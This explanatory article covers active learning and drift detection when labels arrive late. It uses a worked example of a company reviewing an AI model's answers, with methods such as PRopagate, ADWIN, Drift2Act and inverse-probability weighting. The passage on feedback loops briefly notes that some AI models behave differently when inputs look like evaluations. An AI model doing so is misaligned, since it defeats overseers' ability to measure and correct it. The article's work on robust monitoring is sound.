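To make a guess, the method estimates the probability of each class from similar items whose labels are known:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=y} k(x, x_j) + 1}{\sum_j k(x, x_j) + C},$$

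where $C$ is the number of classes and $k$ measures similarity, from 1 for identical items down towards 0 for very different ones. Suppose an outstanding answer resembles two answers that reviewers judged wrong, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6, and one that they judged acceptable, with a similarity of 0.5. Its probability of being wrong is then $(1.5 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.625$. If it resembles no answer with a verdict, the probability is 0.5.

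The method can use these probabilities in two ways.

- *Bagging* draws a random label for each outstanding item according to its probabilities and then scores the new item. It repeats this several times, three in the published tests, and averages the scores.
- *Fuzzy labelling* adds each outstanding item once per class and uses the probabilities as weights. The answer above would count as 0.625 of a "wrong" label and 0.375 of an "acceptable" one.

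Fuzzy labels increase the amount of evidence but hardly change the estimated probability. If the method adds the fuzzy label and repeats the estimate for the same answer, it gets $3.125/5$, which is still 0.625. An uncertainty score depends only on this probability, so it can keep triggering label requests for answers similar to the one already awaiting a label. The expected-gain score from probabilistic active learning also depends on the number of labels nearby, so it falls as requests accumulate.

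### What the tests found

The developers tested the method on twelve data sets. Three were synthetic, five were standard data sets to which they added drift, and four were benchmark streams. The window was 500 items, the budgets were 2%, 8% and 32%, and the delay was constant within each run, at 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 or 300 steps. They compared variable uncertainty, Split and probabilistic active learning against random selection, and ranked the strategies by average accuracy over the whole stream. They ran each configuration ten times, each time offering the strategy a different random 80% of the items.

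Probabilistic active learning had the best average rank without delay but the worst at high delays, where random selection had the best. Variable uncertainty and Split beat random selection only at the 2% budget. One possible reason is that a smaller budget means fewer outstanding requests that a new request could duplicate. With a delay of 200 steps, about four requests are outstanding at a 2% budget, compared with 64 at 32%.

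The developers looked for the cause by plotting the requests of probabilistic active learning on a stream with a single feature and a delay of 200 steps. The requests came in bursts. When the labels for one region of the data expired, the strategy began requesting new ones there. None arrived for 200 steps, so the region still looked empty and the strategy kept requesting labels for it. Meanwhile, the labels for another region expired, and the next burst began there.

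At an 8% budget, such a burst could use up all 16 requests on a region that needed only a few. Labels requested together also expire together, so the region would later become empty again all at once. A strategy that targets the single most valuable region is especially prone to bursts, which may be why the strategy that performed best without delay got worse by the most with it. Variable uncertainty is less prone to bursts because, with a small budget, it labels items at nearly regular intervals.

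Forgetting and Simulating removes both causes. Forgetting makes the strategy request replacements before the old labels expire, and simulating makes the region look less empty after each request. With both corrections and bagging, probabilistic active learning became the best strategy in the tests. Variable uncertainty and Split improved less, and they did better with fuzzy labels than with bagging. This may be because an uncertainty score can be low in a region with a single label, even if that label is a random guess.

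At delays of 250 and 300 steps, variable uncertainty and Split did better with forgetting alone than with both corrections. With a 500-item window, forgetting removes every known label at those delays, so all items look equally uncertain and the strategies pick them more or less regardless of content. This probably explains the result, because selection is then close to random, and random selection was hard to beat at high delays. The developers instead attribute the result to exploration, since a classifier with fewer labels is less certain.

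The evidence has two main weaknesses. The developers report average ranks, which show how often one strategy beat another but not by how many percentage points, and the ranks varied a lot between data sets. The method also needed each label's arrival time in advance. It still helped when delays varied between 0 and 300 steps, but in that test too it was given each item's delay.

### PRopagate

In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, Castellani, Schmitt and Hammer present PRopagate, which they designed for delays that aren't known in advance. PRopagate still guesses outstanding labels but drops the forgetting step, which requires knowing when each label will arrive.

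For each outstanding item, PRopagate finds the three most similar items in the window whose labels are known, and lets them vote on its label. A neighbour's vote has the weight

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\lambda (t_i - t_j)^2\right),$$

where $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the times of the outstanding item and the neighbour, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 by default. The class with the most weight becomes the guessed label. PRopagate then updates the classifier with the known and guessed labels, and scores the new item.

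The weights favour recent neighbours because their labels are less likely to be outdated. Suppose the neighbours are 5, 10 and 15 steps older than the outstanding item, which gives them weights of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.11. If the newest is labelled "acceptable" and the other two are labelled "wrong", the guess is "acceptable", by 0.78 to 0.47.

Over long gaps, PRopagate effectively copies the label of the newest neighbour instead of taking a vote. If the three neighbours are 200, 210 and 230 steps older, the newest has more than $10^{17}$ times the weight of the next newest. A real vote with a long delay would need a much smaller $\lambda$.

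Castellani and colleagues tested PRopagate on nine data streams, four synthetic and five real. In seven of them, they introduced drift halfway through by gradually corrupting the most informative features. The classifier started with 100 labelled items and then used a 500-item window. Budgets ranged from 5% to 100%. They drew delays either from a uniform distribution that started at 50 steps or from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 steps and a mean that ranged from 0 to 300 steps. They set negative delays to zero. They repeated every experiment 50 times.

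PRopagate was significantly more accurate than Forgetting and Simulating with bagging when both used the same query strategy. It did best with probabilistic active learning. On three of the data sets, it came close to the accuracy of labelling everything with a budget of only 25%. It was slightly more accurate than Forgetting and Simulating even when the normal distribution of delays had an average of zero. About half of the labels were still late in that case, but Forgetting and Simulating assumed that none were.

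The comparison puts Forgetting and Simulating at some disadvantage. It received the average delay but not the delay of each item, which it had in its developers' own tests. That is a realistic handicap, and it doesn't seem to be a large one. In a separate experiment, Castellani and colleagues gave Forgetting and Simulating the wrong average delay, and its accuracy fell by 0.87% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.21% to 2.15%. They think PRopagate gains more from relying on recent labels, since a model trained before the drift makes poor guesses after it. (They also tested drift detectors and a budget that rises after a drift, but PRopagate beat its rival with a fixed budget too.)

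### Slow labels and fast ones

Neither method accounts for whether a label is worth a long wait. Parreira and Prati studied a setting where this matters a lot, because the labeler can work on only one item at a time. New items collect in a buffer while the labeler is busy. When the label is ready, the strategy picks one item from the buffer and discards the rest.

The experiment compared ordinary uncertainty sampling with a version that also considers the expected wait. This version predicts an item's class, estimates the wait from earlier items of that class, and gives priority to items that are both uncertain and quick to label. The printed formula divides the margin by the wait and picks the smallest result, which would favour slow items. Presumably it should multiply them instead. The test used the Electricity data, with labels for falling prices delayed twice as long as labels for rising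 prices. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

| Delay in steps (rising / falling) | Random | Uncertainty | Uncertainty and wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 100 | 70.8% | 70.8% | 69.3% |
| 300 / 600 | 64.8% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| 600 / 1,200 | 58.1% | 51.2% | 61.4% |
| 1,500 / 3,000 | 54.4% | 56.8% | 57.0% |

Compared with ordinary uncertainty sampling, considering the wait lowered accuracy slightly at the shortest delay and raised it by up to ten percentage points at longer ones. But longer delays also meant fewer labels in this setting, with only 15 to 30 reaching the classifier from the whole stream at the longest delay. Much of the decline in accuracy is therefore due to having fewer labels rather than to labels being out of date. The results also come from a single data set. Preferring quick labels risks neglecting a class whose labels arrive slowly and missing changes in it, so Parreira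 and Prati tested another version that makes some of its picks at random. It had the highest accuracy at the longest delay, 57.6%.

Gaikwad arrives at nearly the opposite advice for a case in which the learner can pay to get some labels immediately. It should speed up the labels with the highest value of

$$\Delta(x) \cdot P(D > W \mid x),$$

where $\Delta(x)$ measures how much plausible models disagree about the item, and the second factor is the probability that its delay $D$ exceeds the cut-off $W$. $\Delta(x)$ is the share of models that predict one class times the share that predict the other. Suppose the models split evenly on one answer, which has a 10% chance of being late. Its value is $0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.025$. If they split 80 to 20 on another, which has a 60% chance of being late, its value is $0.16 \times 0.6 = 0.096$. The second label is the better one to speed up, because the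 first will probably arrive in time anyway.

In simulations, this rule beat random choice, disagreement alone and lateness alone at every budget. It also has a mathematical guarantee on how fast it eliminates candidate models, but not on the final classifier's error rate.

The two pieces of advice fit different situations. If a slow case keeps a reviewer from reading others, quick cases are preferable. If a company can move a case to the front of the queue without delaying the others much, it should do that for informative cases that would otherwise come back late. However, hurried labels may be less accurate. Gaikwad also simulated labels that became more reliable the longer the learner waited for them. With a fixed period for collecting data, a moderate wait gave a lower error than no wait.

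### When late labels do harm

Better selection reduces the number of label requests, but the labels still describe older items. In *DT-GOL*, a model with a delay of $L$ steps learns at time $t$ from an item that arrived at time $t - L$, then classifies the current one. This delay matters more when the data change faster. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (Awad and Sengar, 2026) captures this by dividing the delay by the duration of the drift. A delay of 2,500 items is a quarter of a drift that lasts 10,000 items, so labels that arrive at any point during the drift are still fairly relevant. If the drift lasts 1,250 items, it can be over before its first label arrives.

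Awad and Sengar study methods that create artificial examples of a rare class. They warn that examples based on an outdated concept can reinforce the old decision boundary. Guessed labels carry a similar risk if they are used for training as well as selection.

*WISE-ATTA* has the most striking results on harm from late labels. Its method adapts an image classifier as it works through a stream of images in batches of 64. Most of the adaptation needs no labels and makes the classifier's predictions more confident. An occasional label keeps this from going wrong.

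The method counts the confident predictions in each batch and requests a label if the count is high compared with the last 250 batches. It favors confident batches, the reverse of uncertainty sampling, because a single label is more likely to be useful when the model is already fairly stable. The threshold for requesting a label falls when the method has used fewer labels than planned and rises when it has used more. Within a chosen batch, the method requests the label for the image whose prediction differs most from that of a running average of recent versions of the model.

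The delay tests used labels for half of the batches, and the labels arrived up to 200 batches late. The tests covered two sets of images, ImageNet-R (30,000 artistic renditions of objects) and ImageNet-K (50,000 sketches), and two classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a newer vision transformer. A delay of 200 batches is about 43% of the ImageNet-R stream and 26% of the ImageNet-K stream. The table gives the error rates of *WISE-ATTA* and of TENT, a standard method that adapts without labels.

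| Classifier and images | No labels (TENT) | No delay | 50 batches | 100 batches | 200 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | 57.8% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-K | 69.5% | 64.6% | 65.3% | 65.2% | 66.2% |
| Transformer, ImageNet-R | 53.4% | 43.4% | 47.2% | 57.8% | 70.5% |
| Transformer, ImageNet-K | 65.6% | 58.0% | 67.9% | 71.9% | 93.0% |

Even very late labels were better than none for the ResNet-50, but for the transformer, labels were worse than none once the delay reached 50 batches on ImageNet-K and 100 on ImageNet-R. With a delay of 200 batches on ImageNet-K, the transformer got 93% of the images wrong, compared with about 66% without labels.

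*WISE-ATTA* had the lowest error in 14 of 20 comparisons with a rival method and with a version of itself that spaces its labels evenly, but it is less robust to delay than that total suggests. It won only two of the eight comparisons that combined the transformer with a delay. Of its other 12 wins, ten were with the ResNet-50, where delay hardly mattered, and two were with the transformer and no delay.

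The late labels in these tests were still correct, since a sketch of a dog still shows a dog 200 batches later. The paper's explanation is that the model had changed too much since the labels were requested, so a correction chosen for its old state did damage in the new one. This suggests that even correct verdicts can do harm if a company uses them to adjust a model that has changed in the meantime. Regularly retraining a monitor from scratch on all recent verdicts would probably be less risky than adjusting it after every late verdict.

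### The 1,000 outstanding reviews

In the worked example, 1,000 reviews are outstanding at any time, 200 for each of the last five days. Suppose the company trains its monitor on the verdicts for answers from the last 14 days. Of the 2,800 reviews requested in that period, 1,800 have come back. By the time today's verdicts arrive, 1,000 of those 1,800 will have dropped out of the 14-day window, and the 1,000 outstanding ones will have arrived. The rule that picks today's answers should therefore rely on the 800 verdicts that will still count, plus some assumption about the 1,000 still outstanding.

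Ignoring the delay would do much less harm with a 30-day window than with a seven-day one. With a seven-day window, the company has only 400 usable verdicts, and all of them will have expired in five days. With a 30-day window, it has 5,000, and 4,000 of them will still count in five days.

The rule should at least assume that the 1,000 verdicts will arrive. Suppose users start asking 100 questions a day about a new medicine, and the company has no verdicts on the topic. A rule that uses expected gain and ignores outstanding reviews would assign the answers the maximum gain of 16.7 percentage points for five days. It could send all 500 to review, which would take up half of the reviewers' time. If the rule counts each outstanding review as half "acceptable" and half "wrong", the expected gain falls to 2.2 points after 20 requests, and the remaining reviews can go to other topics. A company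 that picks all 200 answers at the end of the day should also add each pick to the outstanding reviews before making the next, because the day's picks may otherwise duplicate one another.

Assuming what the verdicts will be is riskier. Under the new standard, answers about medicine doses must mention a pharmacist. If the company reviews answers at random, about 30 reviews of dose answers are outstanding after five days. The monitor still gives such answers a high probability of being acceptable, so Forgetting and Simulating would predict "acceptable" for nearly all 30 if it used the monitor's probabilities. PRopagate would do the same, because the most recent verdicts on similar answers date from before the change. Most of the 30 will actually fail, but the predictions would make the topic look well understood when it most needs reviews.

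After a known change in the standard, the rule for choosing outputs to review should count outstanding reviews as evidence that will arrive, but treat either result as equally likely. After a change of model, it should not count them as coverage of the new version, because they all concern the old one. Otherwise it will hold back reviews of topics on which nobody has yet checked any of the new model's answers.

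The company can also use guesses in place of missing labels when it estimates its error rate, but this takes more care. Prati and de Faria count each outstanding item according to the model's class probabilities until its label arrives. If the monitor gives the 1,000 answers an average 5% chance of being wrong, their method adds 50 expected errors to the count. If the true rate is 8%, the count is 30 errors too low until the verdicts come in. The bias depends on how closely the probabilities match actual frequencies (their calibration). In experiments, this correction recovered recall (the share of actual positives that the model finds) on some real data sets, but it only partly corrected precision (the share of predicted positives that are right).

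The company doesn't need to know the exact delay for any of this. It can look up how long its recent reviews took, and tests by Castellani and colleagues suggest that a moderately wrong figure does little harm. The number of reviews matters more. In its developers' tests, the benefit of Forgetting and Simulating was less visible at small budgets, because a handful of labels gives unreliable guesses. At Anthropic's pace of review, roughly 50 reviews are outstanding at most, few enough that someone could read through the list and remove the duplicates by hand.

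## Detecting drift and moving the budget in response

The strategies described so far spend the label budget at a roughly even rate. According to *QueryMarket* (2026), which proposes a method for buying labels, most work on streaming active learning assumes a fixed budget or a cap on the total number of labels. But new labels are more useful just after the data changes, when the old ones have become unreliable, so several research groups have tried to detect drift and request many labels right after it, and fewer when the data is stable. Detecting drift in time is harder than moving the budget, because the best evidence of drift is often in labels that haven't arrived yet.

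### Watching errors

One group of drift detectors tracks the error rate on labelled items. DDM (the Drift Detection Method) signals drift when the error rate rises well above its lowest level so far. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, compares older results with newer ones. Here, the results would be reviewers' verdicts.

1. Record each verdict as 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was acceptable, and add it to a window of recent verdicts.
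2. Cut the window into an older and a newer part and compare their error rates. Repeat this for other cuts.
3. If the rates differ by more than a threshold at any cut, signal a drift and drop the older part.
4. Otherwise keep everything, so that the window grows while nothing changes.

The original threshold is

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}},$$

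where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of verdicts in the older and newer parts, $n$ is their sum, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm.

Suppose the version that goes live on day 10 raises the assistant's error rate from 5% to 15%. Verdicts on it start to arrive on day 15, at 200 a day. With 2,000 older verdicts in the window and $\delta = 0.05$, ADWIN needs about 900 new ones, so it signals the drift on day 19. By then the new version has given more than 90,000 answers. A rise to 25% would need only about 165 new verdicts, and ADWIN would signal it on day 15. (Practical versions use a tighter threshold and react somewhat sooner.)

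The calculation assumes that the company picks the 200 answers at random. Prati and de Faria point out that an error rate based only on labelled items has selection bias. A constant bias wouldn't affect ADWIN much, but a query strategy with a moving threshold can start to send harder answers to review. The error rate among reviewed answers then rises even though the assistant hasn't got worse. A detector that uses only the random reviews avoids this problem, but at 20 random reviews a day, it takes 45 days to collect 900 verdicts.

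A single detector for the whole stream can also miss a problem in one topic. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) studied a system in which AI models judge another AI system's outputs. A cheap judge scores every output, and a stronger one scores a sample. When quality fell slightly in one topic, a monitor for the whole stream never raised an alarm, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of items. Separate monitors for each topic caught the problem at the same sampling rates.

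Li also tested the common practice of rerunning a significance test on a rolling window after every new result. This raised false alarms on 75% of unchanging streams in one data set and 67% in another. The 5% risk of a false alarm applies to a single test, but a dashboard may run the test hundreds of times.

Awad and Sengar note that methods for drifting streams generally assume that labels arrive in time for both detection and updating. In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, Castellani and colleagues tested the drift detector ADWIN with late labels, scoring it on whether it found the drift and how soon. On the stream whose results they report, ADWIN did well only with label budgets above 25% and latency below 200 steps. Otherwise, it missed the drift or found it after the classifier had recovered through its ordinary label requests.

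The 25% figure doesn't carry over directly to larger streams. The stream it came from had 4,000 items and drifted halfway through, so a 25% budget provided about 500 labels after the drift. The company in the worked example collects 500 verdicts in two and a half days with a 2% budget. At Anthropic's pace of 50 reviews a week, collecting 500 would take ten weeks.

Detecting drift takes enough labels, even when they arrive immediately. *Dynamic budget allocation for sparsely labeled drifting data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2024) used ADWIN on streams of 100,000 items with no label delay. At a base budget of 1%, ADWIN detected drifts late or not at all and raised many false warnings in stable periods. At 5%, it detected gradual drifts before their midpoint.

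### Watching inputs

Other detectors compare the inputs themselves and need no labels. The Hellinger Distance Drift Detection Method works on batches, for example one day's questions.

1. For each feature, such as topic or length, compute the share of items in each category or range during a reference period.
2. Do the same for the latest batch.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets of shares are, and average the result over all features.
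4. If the distance has changed much more than it usually does between batches, signal a drift and start a new reference period. Otherwise, add the batch to the reference.

With reference shares $p_i$ and new shares $q_i$, the distance is

$$H = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

The distance runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares with nothing in common. If tax questions jump from 5% of traffic to 30% overnight, the distance is about 0.25. Chance differences between two days of 10,000 questions are typically around 0.005, so the detector can signal the change the same evening.

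Castellani and colleagues used this detector for the rest of their tests because it depends on neither the budget nor the latency. But most of their drifts came from corrupted input features, which is the kind of change an input detector can find. Such a detector would miss the company's new rule on medicine doses, which leaves the questions and answers unchanged.

Input detectors also raise alarms over harmless changes. If a newspaper recommends the assistant for crossword clues, the mix of questions changes sharply, but the assistant may answer the new questions very well. Aguiar and Cano warn that such alarms can force unnecessary adaptation, which is one reason they monitor errors instead.

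Comparing one feature at a time can also miss changes in how features combine. For example, the shares of Spanish questions and of tax questions can both stay constant while Spanish tax questions double. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation in their own detector in *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that relying on one detection method leaves unknown blind spots. Using both kinds of detector helps, but if the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same, neither can detect the change until new labels arrive.

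### Before the first new label

*DT-GOL* tries to adapt during this interval, which it calls the "blind adaptation zone", by guessing the missing labels. It links each recent item to the nearest item in a denser region of the data and spreads the known labels along these links. Each guess is a probability that combines the classifier's prediction, the usual prediction for that class, and the guesses for neighbouring items.

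The method limits the damage from bad guesses by keeping two classifiers. One learns only from real labels. The other is a temporary copy that also learns from the guesses, and it is discarded after contributing to the current prediction so that its mistakes don't build up. On ten real data sets, removing this arrangement lowered accuracy by 5.35% in relative terms, while removing the guesses lowered it by 3.19%.

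The interval before the first new labels arrive was tested on SEA, a synthetic stream with a known drift. *DT-GOL* reached 63.9% accuracy in that interval, the same as the best competing method, but its worst drop was smaller (12.7 percentage points against 21.3). SEA usually drifts through a change in the labelling rule alone, which can't be detected from the inputs. This may be why the guesses didn't improve average accuracy. Adapting in the wrong direction can also be worse than not adapting. In the wider comparison, one method designed for late labels ranked below a basic method that waits for them.

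Lamaakal and colleagues instead restrict what a system may do while its error rate is in doubt. Their controller, Drift2Act, compares recent inputs with a reference period and checks whether the model has become less certain. Once late labels arrive, it also checks calibration. From these signals, it estimates the probability of no drift, a change in inputs, a change in the correct labels, or a change in one subgroup. It then requests labels for a random sample from a recent window and computes an upper limit on the error rate:

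$$U = \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\delta}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the share of errors among the $n$ sampled items and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low. If $U$ is above a target, the controller hands outputs over to people and schedules a rollback to an earlier model or a retraining. If $U$ is below it, the controller chooses something cheaper, such as recalibrating the model's probabilities.

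The limit is cautious. With 200 random reviews, a 5% error rate and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 23.8%, which is above the 20% target in the published tests. With 1,000 reviews, it falls to 14.3%. The full method is even stricter because it accounts for repeating the calculation over time.

In a test on tissue images from several hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps late, Drift2Act never exceeded the target error rate. Drift2Act without the upper limit exceeded it on seven steps, and a system that only raised alarms exceeded it on 46. Recovery took 62 steps with Drift2Act and 210 with alarms alone. Detection took about as long in both cases (20 and 22 steps), so the benefit came from acting on the alarm.

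Reviewers who read 200 answers a day can't check all 10,000 that an assistant gives, but rolling the assistant back to its previous version is realistic. Lamaakal and colleagues rate a rollback as less demanding than retraining, at 1.5 units compared with 12. Their limit still doesn't directly apply to the newest outputs, because the sampled window ends one label delay before the present.

### A burst of reviews

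Castellani and colleagues propose a rule that moves labels towards the period after a drift without increasing the total. When the detector signals a drift, the budget rises from $b$ to $b_{\text{high}}$, then falls to $b_{\text{low}}$, and finally returns to $b$. If the whole cycle lasts $\Delta T$, the high phase must last

$$T_{\text{high}} = \Delta T\,\frac{b-b_{\text{low}}}{b_{\text{high}}-b_{\text{low}}}$$

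for the total to come out the same. The best of the settings they tried was four times the normal budget followed by half of it. With a cycle of 1,000 steps, that means 143 steps at the high rate and 857 at the low one.

In the worked example, a 49-day cycle has 800 reviews a day for 7 days and then 100 a day for 42 days. The total is 9,800 reviews (5,600 + 4,200), the same as 200 a day for 49 days.

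The five-day delay weakens this plan considerably. The first verdicts from the burst arrive on its sixth day, when the company has already requested 4,000 of the 5,600 reviews. If those verdicts show that nearly all the new errors concern medicine doses, only 1,600 reviews remain for examining them. The company would probably do better to request 800 reviews a day for two days, return to 200 a day for three, and use the remaining 3,400 once the first verdicts are in.

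The plan also needs four times as many reviewers for a week. Without them, the burst changes which answers people read but doesn't speed up the reading. In the simulations, the delay didn't depend on how many requests were outstanding, but in a company it would. If the reviewers could still read only 200 answers a day, 4,200 requests would be waiting at the end of the burst. The last of these would wait three weeks before anyone opened it, and the backlog would clear only on day 49.

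Aguiar and Cano object that cutting the budget after a burst leaves the classifier short of labels if another drift follows. Their method, Dynamic Budget Active Learning, runs two copies of ADWIN. When the more sensitive one gives a warning, the budget rises to half of an upper limit. When the stricter one confirms a drift, it rises to the full limit for a set number of labels, 100 in the main comparison. The budget then returns to its normal level but doesn't drop below it, so frequent alarms increase the total number of labels requested.

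### How much moving the budget helped

In the tests by Castellani and colleagues, the moving budget was significantly more accurate than a fixed one with the same total. With 5% of the labels, it came close to the accuracy of labelling everything. The conditions were favourable, though, because the artificial streams had a single drift, which a detector could find from the inputs. The tests don't show what happens when another drift arrives during the cycle.

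Aguiar and Cano had mixed results. The table shows averages for a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that learns from one item at a time) on synthetic streams with one sudden drift.

| Method | Share labelled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aguiar and Cano | 8.3% | 82.8% |
| Selective sampling, fixed budget | 10% | 80.3% |
| Castellani and colleagues | 10% | 78.5% |
| Variable uncertainty, fixed budget | 10% | 78.1% |
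| Random, fixed budget | 10% | 74.9% |

Fixed budgets of 10% did better after sudden drifts with two other classifiers, adaptive random forests and streaming random patches. After gradual drifts, which are harder to detect from errors, random labelling with a 20% budget was the most accurate for three of the five classifiers. All the labels arrived immediately, so Castellani and colleagues' method could not benefit from its handling of late ones.

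Azizi and colleagues treat how many items to label and which ones to label as separate questions. They trained a classifier to recognise 21 types of smart-home device from network traffic, then ran it on 3.38 million traffic records spanning two years, retraining it after each week. The table shows the results for a labelling cap of 0.1%, which is closer to the rates at which people review AI outputs. F1, averaged here over the device types, combines precision and recall.

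| Choice of items | Number of labels | Share labelled | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Always the cap | 0.100% | 0.897 |
| Least confident | Always the cap | 0.100% | 0.885 |
| Random | Follows a drift detector | 0.083% | 0.893 |
| Random | Follows the number of low-confidence items | 0.087% | 0.894 |
| Random | Varies by chance below the cap | 0.050% | 0.880 |

Random selection beat picking the least confident items on the same labelling budget. The case for letting drift set the number of labels is weaker, because Azizi and colleagues compare that rule with labelling a random amount each week, and the rule used 65% more labels. A straight line between the two purely random results in the table gives an F1 of about 0.891 at a labelling budget of 0.083%. The rule scored 0.893, and the difference is within the variation between runs, so a constant, slightly lower rate might have done just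 as well.

Their rule multiplies the cap by the number of items the detector flags, divided by the highest number in any week so far. A company with a cap of 200 reviews a day could apply it daily. If the detector flags 300 answers today and the highest daily count so far is 1,200, the company reviews 50. After a single unusual day with 6,000 flags, a day with 300 flags would get only 10 reviews, and later days would stay low too because the record never resets.

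Li tested a smoother alternative that raises the sampling rate as evidence of a problem builds up, before any alarm. It cost 21% to 28% as much as having the strong judge score everything. Fixed budgets cost up to 43% as much but detected problems faster, and on the faintest drift the two approaches performed equally well at equal cost. Late verdicts would slow the smoother rule further, because its evidence comes from those verdicts.

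### Releases, new users and new standards

A company knows when it will release a new model, so it can schedule extra reviews in advance without waiting for a detector to signal drift. For example, it can run the new version on 1,000 logged questions a week before the release and have reviewers judge the answers, so that the verdicts are ready on the first day. This removes much of the blind period, although logged questions can't show how users will respond to the new version. A company that rents its model from a supplier may not be able to prepare this way, because the supplier can change the model without notice.

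A change in users often shows up in the inputs the same day. The alarm shows which questions have become more common, but not whether the assistant answers them badly. The company can check that by reviewing a small random sample from the growing topics before it commits to a full burst of reviews. If the assistant gets 20% of tax questions wrong, 50 reviews would find about ten errors.

A gradual change in how reviewers judge answers is harder to detect. If they become stricter, the error rate rises just as it would if the assistant got worse. Having them review old answers again can separate the two causes, because those answers haven't changed.

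Li uses this idea to detect changes in an AI judge. The method sets aside 200 items with human ratings, and the judge rescores one of them for every five items in the stream. The items and their human ratings stay fixed, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the ratings indicates that the judge has changed. If the alarm for this shift comes before the alarm for falling quality, or within a set number of items after it, the method attributes the quality alarm to a change in the judge.

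Li replaced the judge with a newer, slightly more lenient model. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one data set and in 50 of 60 on another, typically after about 500 items. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it also set off alarms about falling quality. With a margin of 300 items, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one data set and in every run on the other. With too few rescorings, the method can identify the wrong cause. When it used 50 reference items and one rescoring per 20 items, it attributed an artificial change in the judge to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

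To detect drift in its human reviewers, the company could slip ten old answers a day into the queue and compare the new verdicts with the old ones. If it drew the answers at random, only about one every three days would concern medicine doses, so it should make sure that the repeats cover sensitive topics. It also has to replace the old verdicts whenever it deliberately changes the standard, or the repeats will keep signalling a change it already knows about.

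### When reviewing causes the change

Lamaakal and colleagues list feedback loops among the causes of drift, and human review can create them. Azizi and colleagues found such a loop when they retrained their classifier and drift detector only on items the detector had flagged. These covered only part of the new behaviour. As retraining continued, the detector flagged fewer and fewer items, although the devices kept changing.

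In the week from 30 July 2022, the F1 for one smart speaker fell from 0.938 to 0.446. Retraining on that week's flagged items didn't help, and the F1 fell to 0.389 the next week. Over the two years, retraining on flagged items gave an average F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.965 for retraining on random items. How the items were chosen explains only part of this gap, because the random approach also labelled about four times as many items (10.15% against 2.66%). It labelled more because the detector trained on random items kept flagging changes.

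A company that retrains its monitor only on the cases the monitor flagged risks the same result. Fewer flags would look like an improvement in the assistant, and a budget tied to the number of flags would shrink just as the monitor was missing more problems. Adding reviews of randomly chosen cases to the training data would help prevent this.

Retraining the assistant on reviewers' verdicts creates drift more directly. Suppose reviewers reject 40 answers about doses and the company trains the assistant to mention a pharmacist. The assistant may also start to mention one in answers about vitamins or pet food, and none of the earlier verdicts cover that behaviour. The company should therefore treat each round of retraining as a small release, with its own date and reviews.

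People also adapt to monitoring. If users learn that certain words send a conversation to review, those with something to hide will avoid those words, and the monitor will flag fewer conversations even if misuse is as common as before. Some AI models also behave differently when their input looks like an evaluation. Random audits of ordinary traffic are harder to evade, because rewording a request doesn't change its chance of selection.

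## Correcting for outputs that were not chosen at random

Random audits are also the easiest reviews to interpret, because the share of errors among them estimates the system's error rate. Monitors and most query strategies favour some answers over others, so the share of errors among the answers they pick depends on the selection rule as well as on the system. If a company knows how likely each answer was to be picked, it can correct for this with simple weights. An automated judge that scores every answer can then make the estimate more precise. These corrections assume that the assistant, its users and the reviewers' standard stay the same, so they don't help with verdicts that have gone out of date.

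### Thirty-two errors in 200 reviews

Suppose the monitor flags 1,000 of the day's 10,000 answers as possibly wrong. The company reviews 100 flagged answers and 100 unflagged ones, each set chosen at random.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong among those reviewed | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Answers each review stands for | 10 | 90 | |
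| Estimated wrong answers | 300 | 180 | 480 |

The raw error rate is 32 out of 200, or 16%. But half of the reviews went to answers the monitor flagged, which make up only a tenth of the total. Each reviewed answer that was flagged stands for 10 answers, and each one that wasn't stands for 90. The 30 errors among the flagged answers therefore represent about 300 wrong answers, and the 2 among the unflagged answers represent about 180, so the estimate is 480 out of 10,000, or 4.8%.

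The raw counts also overstate the monitor's catch rate. The monitor flagged 30 of the 32 errors that reviewers found, or 94%. After weighting, the estimate is about 300 of 480 errors, or 63%.

### The estimator and its conditions

The general method is inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians developed in the 1940s and 1950s. If $y_i$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an acceptable one, $\pi_i$ is the answer's selection probability, and $R$ is the set of reviewed answers, the estimated error rate among $N$ answers is

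$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in R} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

An answer enters the sum with probability $\pi_i$ and then contributes $y_i/\pi_i$, so its average contribution is $y_i$. This holds for every answer, so the estimate is right on average, however much the selection probabilities differ.

The method works only if every answer has a known, nonzero probability of being selected. The company therefore has to record that probability when it selects answers, because it may be impossible to work out later from a log of reviewed answers. Reviewers also have to judge every selected answer. If they skip long answers, those answers are less likely to be reviewed than the recorded probabilities indicate.

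The standard error in the example combines the uncertainty in the two groups:

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 \cdot \frac{0.30 \cdot 0.70}{100} + 0.9^2 \cdot \frac{0.02 \cdot 0.98}{100}} \approx 0.013.$$

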